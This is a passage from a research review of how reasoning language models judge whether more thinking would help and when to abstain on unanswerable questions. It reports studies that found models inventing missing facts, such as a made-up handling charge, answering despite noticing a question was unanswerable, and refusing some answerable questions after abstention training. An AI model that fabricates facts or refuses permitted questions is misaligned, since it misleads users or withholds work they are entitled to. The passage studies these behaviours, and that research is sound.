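The closest thing to a replication on 2026 models gave the opposite result. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of chemicals to try, then received the results. Akke and colleagues made two estimates of the model's beliefs about the best option, one from a judge model's reading of its reasoning and one from the experiments it chose.

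They also corrected a flaw in the original score. Suppose the judge happens to rate an earlier belief 5 points too high. The measured change to the next belief will then be 5 points too low, even if the model hasn't changed its mind. Random errors of this kind make high beliefs seem to fall and low ones seem to rise, which pushes the score below zero. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge's errors one of 5, a perfectly sound reasoner would score

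−5² / (20² + 5²) ≈ −0.06.

This bias is larger than the average forecasting score that He and colleagues reported, but it has the opposite sign, so noise in their judge's ratings would have hidden some entrenchment rather than created it. The judge rated all the steps together, so it probably made similar errors at neighbouring steps, which would make the bias smaller.

After the correction, the score was still negative in every round. The models overreacted to new results and gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. Akke and colleagues found the same overreaction when they disguised the chemistry as a search through arbitrary labels like "Lamborghini" and "birch", so the effect doesn't depend on what the models know about chemistry.

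The two findings are compatible. He and colleagues mostly measured what happens when a model reasons further about the same information, whereas Akke and colleagues gave their models new information in every round. A model could lean too far towards its first impression while thinking and still overreact to new information. Akke and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show whether thinking alone still entrenches the newer models' first impressions.

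## Whether a model can foresee what more thinking would gain

In the example of the 100 mathematical questions, a sound reasoner starts at 50% and expects to get 80% right after an hour of computing. That expected gain of 30 points is the reason to spend the hour, and for coins in sealed boxes it is zero. A language model that could estimate this gain for a new question could use it to tell whether it needs to think longer.

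Researchers have built predictors of three different things, which are easy to confuse because people call all of them confidence:

- A *response forecast* is the chance that one particular answer is right.
- A *capability forecast* is the chance that the model gets the question right when it answers in its usual way.
- A *gain forecast* is how much the chance of a right answer would rise with a given amount of further thinking.

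Only a gain forecast bears directly on compute-limited ignorance. A model may have a 50% chance of being right either because it hasn't finished a calculation or because it is guessing a coin flip, and the other two forecasts can be 50% in both cases.

### One answer or many

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish two kinds of calibration. *Response calibration* compares a forecast with the correctness of a single answer. *Capability calibration* compares it with μ, the share of right answers the model would give if it answered the same question over and over. If one measures both with the Brier score, then on average

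capability score = response score − μ(1 − μ).

Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time. A forecast of 70% has an average response score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This equals μ(1 − μ), the part of the score that comes from randomness in the model's answers, which nobody could predict before the model wrote one. The capability score subtracts this part, so it is a perfect 0.

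Yang and colleagues estimated μ by collecting 100 answers to each question from three open models on seven benchmarks. They compared several ways of forecasting μ before the model starts to answer. One was to ask the model for a probability, and another was to use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the forecast from the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while processing the question. The table gives the capability scores for AIME problems, with lower scores being better. The adjusted row shows the stated probabilities after correction using the model's success rates on training questions.

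| Source of the forecast | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.246 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| Model's stated probability | 0.213 | 0.409 | 0.058 |
| Stated probability, adjusted | 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.055 |
| Probe | 0.109 | 0.058 | 0.097 |

Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities of success were worse than random numbers, but a probe on its activations forecast its success well. gpt-oss-20b's stated probabilities were better forecasts than the probe's. So a model's activations can contain a good forecast that the model doesn't report, but this varies between models.

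A capability forecast can be used to estimate how much a model would gain from starting again from scratch, but not whether longer reasoning would help. If attempts are independent and each has a chance μ of being right, the chance that at least one of k is right is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a model with a μ of 30% has a 76% chance over four attempts. For 64 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of contest problems, the probe on Qwen3-8B predicted this chance with a mean squared error of 0.013. Using a perfect verdict on one answer as the forecast gave an error of 0.154.

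But extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. If a model makes ten random guesses about one hidden coin flip, it has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once, but the guesses give no information about how the coin landed.

### What a larger model would know

In an earlier paper, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to separate what a small model could know from what it couldn't. They worked with single tokens of ordinary text. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. They found tokens about which the small model was unsure, then ran the same text through a larger model from the same family. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was almost certain of the next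 token, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model was unsure too.

They then trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. On new Wikipedia articles, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 or 0.94 for pairs of LLaMA models and 0.87 for a pair of smaller Pythia models. The same probes scored between 0.67 and 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums, with most scores around 0.8. These scores are somewhat inflated because the test left out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately sure. Including them reduced accuracy for one LLaMA pair from about 85% to about 75%.

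Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They showed the small model the same text twice, with a candidate next token filled in the first time. They expected the model to predict that token the second time if it lacked a fact, but not if the text had many good continuations. The method reached an AUROC of up to 0.71 with LLaMA but stayed close to chance with Pythia.

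A larger model's confidence about the next token is a flawed test of whether more thinking would help a smaller one, because the larger model both stores more facts and does more computation for each token. It may predict the token confidently because it has stored a date, or because it can multiply two numbers in a single pass where the smaller model would have to write out the steps. The smaller model would need to look up the date, but it could do the multiplication itself with more tokens. The tokens on which the two models differed were often names, dates and technical terms, so missing facts were probably the more common cause. Isolating the effect of computation requires comparing a model with itself at different thinking budgets.

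### Forecasting the gain from a partial chain of thought

*Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Its method estimates a performance profile for one question and updates it as the model reasons.

1. A model reasons about training problems for up to 8,192 tokens. The researchers cut its reasoning every 512 tokens and have it answer from what it has written so far.
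2. From any cut, the later cuts in the same reasoning show how often the model is right after another 512 tokens, another 1,024, and so on.
3. A small added module learns to predict these success rates from the model's activations. The model itself stays the same. For each of 17 amounts of further thinking, from 0 to 8,192 tokens, the module outputs a probability distribution over the success rate, and the mean of that distribution is the forecast.
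4. On a new problem, the module produces a fresh set of forecasts as the reasoning grows, and a stopping rule uses them to decide whether to continue.

Let ψ(t) be the predicted chance of a right answer after t more tokens, λ the price of a token, and R the value of the best answer so far, where a right answer is worth 1. The model continues if, for some t,

ψ(t) × (1 − R) − λt > 0.

Suppose the model has no usable answer, so R is 0, and the module predicts a 30% chance of success after 2,000 more tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, the expected net gain from continuing is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a penalty of 0.2 per thousand, it is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model should stop. The user can change the penalty without retraining anything.

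The rule assumes that the model can keep whichever answer is better. That is reasonable when something can check the answers, but not for the coin. A guess now and a guess later each have a 50% chance of being right, yet the formula values further thinking at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, before any deduction for the thinking itself. The forecasts could still show that thinking is useless, because ψ(t) would be the same for every t, but one would have to look at the rise in the curve, ψ(t) − ψ(0), instead of the rule's output.

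Zabounidis and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of contest mathematics problems. With the 4-billion model, their stopping rule used 26% fewer tokens on average than fixed limits for the same accuracy, and 21% fewer than a rule that stops when the model's token probabilities indicate low confidence. At equal compute, the rule improved each model's accuracy over fixed limits by up to about 4 percentage points. Using the forecasts to choose among the three models gave a peak accuracy 1.7 points above that of the largest model alone.

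This is good evidence that a model's activations help predict what further tokens would achieve. But the savings are moderate, and the forecasts are least accurate at the beginning, when stopping would save the most. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the module is sometimes overconfident, which leads the model to keep sampling when it should stop. The module's forecasts cover only the next 8,192 tokens, so they can't predict a solution that would take 20,000.

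### Right, wrong or unfinished

A response can fail because the model gives a wrong answer or because it runs out of tokens before giving any. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, predict the two failures separately using *competing-risks* analysis, a method from medical statistics for following patients who may die of one of several causes or still be alive when the study ends. In their version, called CRATER, tokens replace time, and the competing events are finishing correctly and finishing wrongly. A response that reaches the token limit corresponds to a patient who is still alive at the end of the study.

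The method estimates how quickly unfinished responses finish correctly and how quickly they finish wrongly. Suppose 30% of 100 responses finish correctly in the first 500 tokens and 10% finish wrongly, leaving 60. In the next 500 tokens, 20% of those 60 finish correctly and 20% wrongly, which is 12 each. After 1,000 tokens, 42 responses are right, 22 are wrong and 36 are unfinished.

CRATER does the same calculation continuously. If h₁(s) and h₂(s) are the rates of right and wrong finishes after a share s of the token limit, the chance of being unfinished is

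S(s) = exp(−∫₀ˢ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du),

and the chance of having finished correctly is ∫₀ˢ S(u)h₁(u) du. Each rate depends on the model, on how many tokens it has used, and on a numerical summary of the question's text. The forecast comes before the model has written anything and doesn't use its activations.

Jiang and colleagues fitted this to 1,400 questions from the MATH benchmark and tested it on another 1,387. Each of ten models generated ten responses to every question, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. For every model, the rate of correct finishes rose early and then fell. For five of the ten, the rate of wrong finishes eventually overtook it, so a response still running at that stage was more likely to finish wrongly than correctly in its next few tokens. Weak models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, which a higher limit would not have fixed. Several of the stronger models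 mostly failed by running out of tokens, and a higher limit might have let those responses finish correctly.

Using the question's text lowered the forecasts' average squared error only a little, from 0.0973 to 0.0910 across all budgets. A version that used more detail from the text chose a model and token limit for each question. At made-up prices, it cost 53% less than always using the best model, and its accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 97.3%. But choosing models at random in fixed proportions also reached 96.4% and saved 20%. CRATER usually kept the full token limit, so the savings came mainly from choosing cheaper models and are weak evidence about whether it can foresee the benefit of more tokens.

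CRATER also shows that a forecast can mislead badly when it describes a class of questions rather than a particular one. Treating ten attempts as independent, it predicted that 90.1% of questions would get at least one right answer within 512 tokens, but only 51.4% did. A 50% forecast can mean that a model solves this question half the time, or that it always solves half of the questions that look like this one and never solves the others. Ten attempts would almost certainly produce a right answer in the first case, but would do so only half the time in the second. Jiang and colleagues used the training questions to correct for this variation among similar questions and for errors in the single-attempt forecasts, which brought the prediction to 52.1%.

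### Has the reasoning stopped getting anywhere?

One can also predict whether more reasoning would change a model's answer. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the average activations in each step of a model's reasoning. One probe predicted whether the model's current answer was correct, and another predicted whether that answer matched the one the model would give after its full reasoning. The second probe needs no answer key for training, so it can also learn from problems the model never solves.

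They then used a separate set of 450 problems to choose how high a probe's output must be before the model may stop. This statistically limits how often the model stops too early, if new problems resemble those 450. On held-out problems from the same collection of difficult mathematics and science questions, the probes saved up to 60% of thinking tokens with little loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks, they saved at most 20% and in the worst case were no better than a fixed limit.

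In one example, the model reached the right answer at step 38, and the predicted chance that the answer was final rose to 72%. The prediction fell to 48% when the model started checking its work, then rose to 98.5% when the check confirmed the answer.

A model has good reason to stop thinking when its answer won't change, but that doesn't show it has solved the problem. It may be stuck on one it can't solve. The probes tended to cut reasoning short on problems the model failed even with its full budget. Conversely, a model that keeps switching between heads and tails may well change its answer again, but it gains nothing from more thinking.

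Sometimes a model doesn't finish reasoning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 AIME problems. It was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens on 43.5% of them. Its accuracy was 96.5% when it finished and 11.5% when it didn't, so detecting early that it won't finish could save a lot of compute.

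Oladri and colleagues found only a weak warning that the model would fail to finish. After 50 tokens, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.615 whether the model would finish, compared with 0.541 for surface signs such as repeated phrases. Across nine points in the first 300 tokens, the probe's advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). They also reversed any score below 0.5, which raises the average score of even a useless probe. When they reran the same problems with the same settings, the model finished 62.0% of them instead of 56.5%, so at least 11 problems had a different outcome. Failing to finish is partly due to chance, and it is especially common in models that learned to reason by imitating a larger model.

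Whether a response will be correct seems to be easier to forecast early. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracked how a model's uncertainty about each token changed as it reasoned. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in reasoning that led to right answers. On grade-school mathematics, the first 300 tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.80. On small logic puzzles, predictions for two of the five models were close to chance even with the full reasoning.

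### Models often don't act on the forecast

If a model's activations contain a forecast of success, the model could in principle use it to decide where to direct its effort. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, published in August 2026, tested this with exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each problem had a stated point value, and one token budget covered the whole exam. The paper tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two previews of DeepSeek-V4.

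The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given (the correlation between a problem's place on the page and when a model worked on it was 0.68). Point values had almost no effect on how many tokens they used on a problem (correlations between 0.00 and 0.11). On 20-question exams, the five open models did substantial work on 40% of the problems on average, and the two DeepSeek models on 23% and 29%.

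To test whether the models chose the right problems to work on, the researchers gave each model every problem separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and ranked the problems by points earned per token. In one set of 10-question exams, the problems a model chose overlapped with the best-ranked ones by 59%, the overlap expected by chance, and with the earliest problems by 76%. About 32% of all reasoning tokens went to problems that the model had failed even with the large budget. One failure doesn't prove that a problem was beyond the model, but it suggests that the model was unlikely to solve it.

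Telling the models to plan their allocation helped the open ones reach more problems, 54% instead of 40% on the longest exams, but it didn't direct their effort towards valuable problems. When the hardest problems came first and were worth the least, the DeepSeek models still followed the page order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when easy, valuable problems came first. On 20-question exams, dividing the budget equally would have beaten the models' own allocation by 5 points on average. The models allocated slightly better than an equal split on five-question exams, where they had enough budget to attempt most of the problems.

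Qwen3-8B, one of the models in these exams, did substantial work on only 34% of the problems in a 20-question exam, although Yang and Zabounidis both obtained useful forecasts from its activations. Both results can hold because a probe learns from thousands of recorded successes and failures how to extract a forecast from the activations, while the model's own choice of tokens may not depend on the same information.

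*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account. It argues that models can detect when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling one token at a time hides this ability. It also reports that models often continue long after finding an answer. In one case, a model reached the right answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

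Their evidence comes from a search that follows several lines of reasoning at once and keeps the ones that the model gives the highest average probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with ordinary sampling, using 3,419 tokens per response. With the search, it got 92% right using 2,609. Once the search had selected a promising line of reasoning, the marker that ends the model's thinking usually ranked first among the possible next tokens as soon as it appeared.

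This shows that models assign high probability to short, effective reasoning, which is useful for training them to be concise. It doesn't show that a model following a single line of reasoning can predict whether the next thousand tokens will help. The search compares alternatives that an ordinary run never produces, and the response length doesn't include the ones it discards. Stopping after finding the answer is also easier than judging whether more thinking would solve a problem that is still unsolved.

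### Solvability or familiar signs of difficulty?

A predictor could do well in most of these experiments by recognising problems that look hard. For example, David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe that predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84 after the model had written only four tokens of reasoning. The test set had 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones.

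With those success rates, knowing only whether each problem was easy or hard would be enough to score about 0.77. Most of the probe's apparent foresight could therefore be recognition of difficulty. The probe still scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so it detected more than the two labels. But problems within each group also differ in difficulty, and after only four tokens the model can't have done much of the work.

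David also allowed the model only 512 tokens per response, so it probably failed some problems because it ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning. A probe trained on those results learns to predict failure both for problems that need more tokens and for problems on which more tokens wouldn't help, but a forecast of the gain from more thinking has to tell the two apart.

Thought calibration tests this more directly. Wu and colleagues found that their correctness probe was overconfident, which they attribute to test problems that the model couldn't solve at any budget they tried. Their probe for whether the answer would change was better calibrated, including on new benchmarks, but its savings fell sharply there. This suggests that it relied partly on the style of its training problems.

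Recognising difficulty is still useful. People also judge how long a problem will take from similar ones they have seen. Judging by resemblance fails when two questions look alike but more thinking helps with one more than the other. The prime bet and the bet about the slip of paper are both about whether a number near a trillion is prime, but the digits are available in only one of them.

Nobody has tested gain forecasts on pairs like that. Re-FORC and CRATER were trained only on mathematics problems with known answers, and thought calibration on mathematics and science, so none of them had to recognise a question that thinking can't settle. If more tokens raised success on nearly every training problem, a module might predict the same rise for a sealed coin. Training on both kinds of question could correct this for familiar cases, but open conjectures have no known answers to train on.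 No fast predictor could tell whether a string came from a good pseudorandom generator or from coin tosses noticeably better than chance.

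## Questions that no amount of thinking can settle

In a word problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. If the problem omits the sprint length, no amount of arithmetic can determine the weekly distance. A model given the incomplete problem can point out that the length is missing, ask for it, or make one up.

Pairs like this come closest to directly testing whether a model can tell the two kinds of ignorance apart. The two versions look much the same, but thinking can settle only one of them. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines missing-premise problems exactly. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from premises P. Deleting a premise creates a missing-premise problem if F had exactly one member before the deletion and has none or several after it. The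 definition depends on what the premises imply, not on how hard the implication is to find, so it covers empirical uncertainty and excludes compute-limited ignorance.

Fan and colleagues built 582 such pairs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that includes the one about James's sprints. They deleted one number from each problem, then checked by hand that the remaining information was not enough to find the answer.

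| Model | Abstained when a number was missing | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 16.0% | 1,896 | 5,024 |

The reasoning models wrote more than twice as much when thinking couldn't help. Some extra thought is reasonable, since a solver has to check that the remaining numbers don't determine the missing one. But that doesn't justify DeepSeek-R1 spending thousands of tokens and several minutes on the question "What is the value of a?", which came with no other information, before answering 2.

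s1.1-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with further training in reasoning, so that training apparently cut abstention from 44% to 16%. But o1 abstained more often than any of the non-reasoning models, so learning to reason doesn't have to have this effect.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, with 20 models and over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science. Larger thinking budgets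 improved accuracy on solvable problems but generally reduced abstention further. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

"I don't know" is an acceptable reply to all these questions, but the next step differs. The owner can weigh the dog and look up the recent event, but nothing will settle a matter of taste. The benchmark also has a category for questions without a documented, agreed answer, which would include an unsolved problem in mathematics. An abstention score measures only whether a model declines to answer, not whether it can identify what would help answer the question.

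### Noticing without stopping

A model that invents a sprint length may not have noticed that one was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that the second happens often. They gave five open models contest problems altered to be unanswerable, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. On the problems in their main comparison, abstention ranged from 16.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. Some of the other responses invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. The rest were still reasoning without making progress when they reached the 10,000-token limit.

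Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that would have run out of tokens, the model correctly replied "I don't know." The models could also usually explain why the question was unanswerable, but the request for an explanation had already revealed that it was.

Probes on the models' activations gave better evidence, because they had to separate unanswerable problems from answerable ones. Liu and colleagues trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were over 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But their accuracy rose steadily during the reasoning, so they may partly have detected doubts the models had already written down.

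Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, put numbers on the gap. A judge model read each piece of reasoning and recorded whether it recognised that information was missing. They then compared this with whether the final answer abstained, for two models under four conditions:

| Condition | DeepSeek 14B noticed | DeepSeek 14B abstained | Qwen3-30B noticed | Qwen3-30B abstained |
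|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Told to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The paper's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to write a verdict on whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop immediately if the verdict is no. This nearly closed the gap between detecting a problem and abstaining, with both models abstaining in over 99% of the cases where they detected one.

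Models do sometimes notice that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway, but more of their failures come from not noticing. Out of 100 unanswerable questions, the unmodified DeepSeek model abstained on about 19, noticed the problem but answered anyway on 27, and never noticed on 55 (figures rounded). Even if it had abstained every time it noticed a problem, it would still have answered more than half of the questions. The Qwen model noticed the problem no more often with Judge-Then-Solve than with a simple instruction.

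It also made both models too cautious. They declined 7.6% and 5.3% of the answerable questions, and their accuracy on those questions fell by 5.0 and 4.1 percentage points. Deciding whether a question can be answered before trying to solve it suits the problem about James's sprints, where it is easy to see what information the calculation needs, but not the detective's case, which has many clues to work through.

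### Why training might favour answering

Reinforcement learning for reasoning typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. If every training problem has an answer, concluding that information is missing is also always a mistake. A model trained this way could still detect accurately when information is missing but learn never to act on it.

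Some evidence supports this account. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, a single instruction had a large effect, which also suggests that much of the ability was already there.

Gu and colleagues used a different reward, and it treats the two kinds of ignorance differently. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0. On an answerable one, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining −1. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability u that information is missing, and a chance c that its answer is right if nothing is missing. Abstaining is worth u − (1 − u) and answering is worth (1 − u)c, so abstaining pays only if

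u > (1 + c)/(2 + c).

Even a model with no chance of solving the problem (c = 0) should abstain only if u is above one half. Under this reward, abstaining therefore indicates that information is missing, not merely that the model can't solve the problem. The drawback is that a model stuck on a hard but complete problem does better by guessing than by abstaining.

Noticing missing information is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. A model that questioned whether information was missing in every problem would score 100%, so any such score has to be compared with the same model's rate of false alarms on complete problems.

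### How people compare

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (September 2026) put the same kinds of question to people. Participants read mathematical and common-sense questions, chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and then typed either the answer or what was missing. The researchers analysed 83 of the 126 participants after excluding those who failed an attention check. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both.

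Seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters abstained less reliably than the people did, and probably wrote more on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones. A separate judge model found that the models first mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning. When a prompt stressed that the task was important, the models wrote about 290 extra tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 on answerable ones, so most of the added effort went to questions it couldn't help answer.

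The comparison somewhat favors people because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and had a button for each, while the models had to write a free response. However, the models did have a prompt warning them that information might be missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalizes reasoning past the point of discovery. If a response has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward is

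0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Suppose a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and eventually abstains. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625 if it continues to sentence 40, and about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12. A model could inflate its score by delaying its first mention of the gap, but in practice the models mostly shortened the text after that mention.

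Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A plain penalty on length lowered accuracy by 9 points. But a reward for right outcomes alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the models could learn to abstain without any pressure to be brief. All these models were trained on the same set of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable.

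### Taking evidence away

An experimenter can also remove some of the evidence, rather than a premise, and see whether confidence falls. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, showing it up to 18 still frames from each video and then only 6. The model's stated confidence fell from 83.2% to 80.4%, while the probability of its answer token rose from 87.0% to 87.6%. Ortiz concludes that removing 67% of the evidence changed confidence by less than 6%, and that the model's confidence doesn't reflect its lack of knowledge.

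That conclusion is too strong. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames, and neighbouring frames mostly show the same thing. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, a 3.8-point drop in accuracy, while stated confidence fell by 2.8 points. Stated confidence also still worked as a filter. When Ortiz accepted only answers above a fixed level of confidence, the error rate was about 9% with either number of frames, though the share of questions with accepted answers fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

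Ortiz's other condition is more telling. Showing six frames from only one half of the video removes everything that happened in the other half.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 86.1% |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 87.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 4 to 5 points when half of the video was missing, but the token probability hardly changed. This result is suggestive at best because the test had just 300 questions. A better test would remove exactly the frames that show the answer.

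In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used logic puzzles in which an object is hidden in one of three boxes. If the clues rule out two boxes, the object must be in the third. If they rule out only one, it could be in either of the others. The puzzles in each pair differ by a single premise. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off, on 150 puzzles that the clues settle and 300 that they don't.

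The model was consistently certain when it should have been. The rate at which it was wrongly certain depended on how it had to respond: 14% when it completed a sentence with a word like "is" or "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may be too high, because a model could give a 5 to mean it was certain that the clues didn't settle the question. Still, a test that uses only numerical ratings could miss uncertainty that the same model expresses in words.

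The researchers also looked inside the network for *features*, patterns of activity that respond to particular concepts. They found 20 that seem to drive expressions of uncertainty. Suppressing these removed "might" from the model's output even where it had been appropriate, while suppressing the 20 leading certainty features changed nothing. This model seems to be assertive by default and to need a small, specific signal to hedge. Amplifying the uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 wrongly certain sentences and 30 of the 82 cases where the answer should have been "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 wrong ratings. The researchers amplified the features only in cases they already knew to be errors, so the result is good evidence about the mechanism but not yet a usable fix.

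### Agents that can think or look

An agent that can ask questions or use tools can do better than abstain. In the worked bet, the best choice depended on the value of computing and of opening the box. Researchers have begun to train models to make parts of that decision.

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recognise when they have enough information. In the medical version, a model follows a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, and decides after each exchange whether to stop and let another model make the diagnosis. The training examples are pairs of conversations that differ in their final exchange. The conversation is labelled "stop" if that exchange raises the diagnostic success rate by at least 50%, and "continue" if it leaves the rate below 30%. GPT-4o wrote a justification for each decision.

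The researchers used pairs to prevent shortcuts. A model trained on ordinary examples learned to stop when the conversation got long, whatever the patient had said. With paired examples, the tendency to stop jumped at the exchange that supplied the decisive fact. On 102 new conversations, half of them altered twins, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time, and a model trained on pairs without justifications did so 84.9% of the time. Adding the justifications lowered this to 66.3%, although the full method was best at choosing stopping points in complete conversations. On skin conditions, which were not in its training data, the full method also did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, while the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse.

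A separate version learned when to stop thinking about mathematics problems, and got more AIME problems right with fewer tokens. Neither version had to choose between thinking and asking, because the medical model could only ask or stop, and the mathematics model could only think or stop.

*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its agents use tools and have a shared budget, so more thinking leaves less for later searches. During training, the researchers save the agent's situation partway through a task and finish the task twice from there, once with a short allowance for reasoning before the next action and once with a long one. The difference in the final results estimates the value of computation, which here means how much the extra thinking helped. A small controller learns to predict this difference, subtracts a penalty for using up the budget, and chooses the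 long allowance if the result isn't negative.

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory questions, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory questions, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

On programming, PORA matched the long allowance's success rate with about half the tokens. Training the controller on shuffled results lowered its success rate to 65.9%, below even the short allowance, so the paired comparisons carried useful information. The gains in accuracy are less certain. PORA's 6.5-point lead on the first memory task is a difference of 10 questions out of 155, and on the second task it did worse than always thinking longer. The memory controllers were also trained on at most two dozen pairs. PORA sets only the length of the reasoning, and the underlying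 model still determines whether to search next.

Reading more text doesn't necessarily give a model more evidence. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) studied models that debate a question by reading one another's answers, where every token used for reading leaves one fewer for thinking. In 93% of 980 settings, having the models answer independently and then vote worked at least as well as debate. The debaters had all seen the same question, so their messages could pass on reasoning but no new facts about the world.

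Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, argue that agents need to treat gathering evidence as a decision in its own right. They borrow the term *epistemic action* from cognitive science for an action that improves the basis of a later choice. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its other side doesn't bring it closer to being solved, but it makes the next move easier to judge. An agent that sees only one face can't infer the hidden colours by reasoning about the visible ones.

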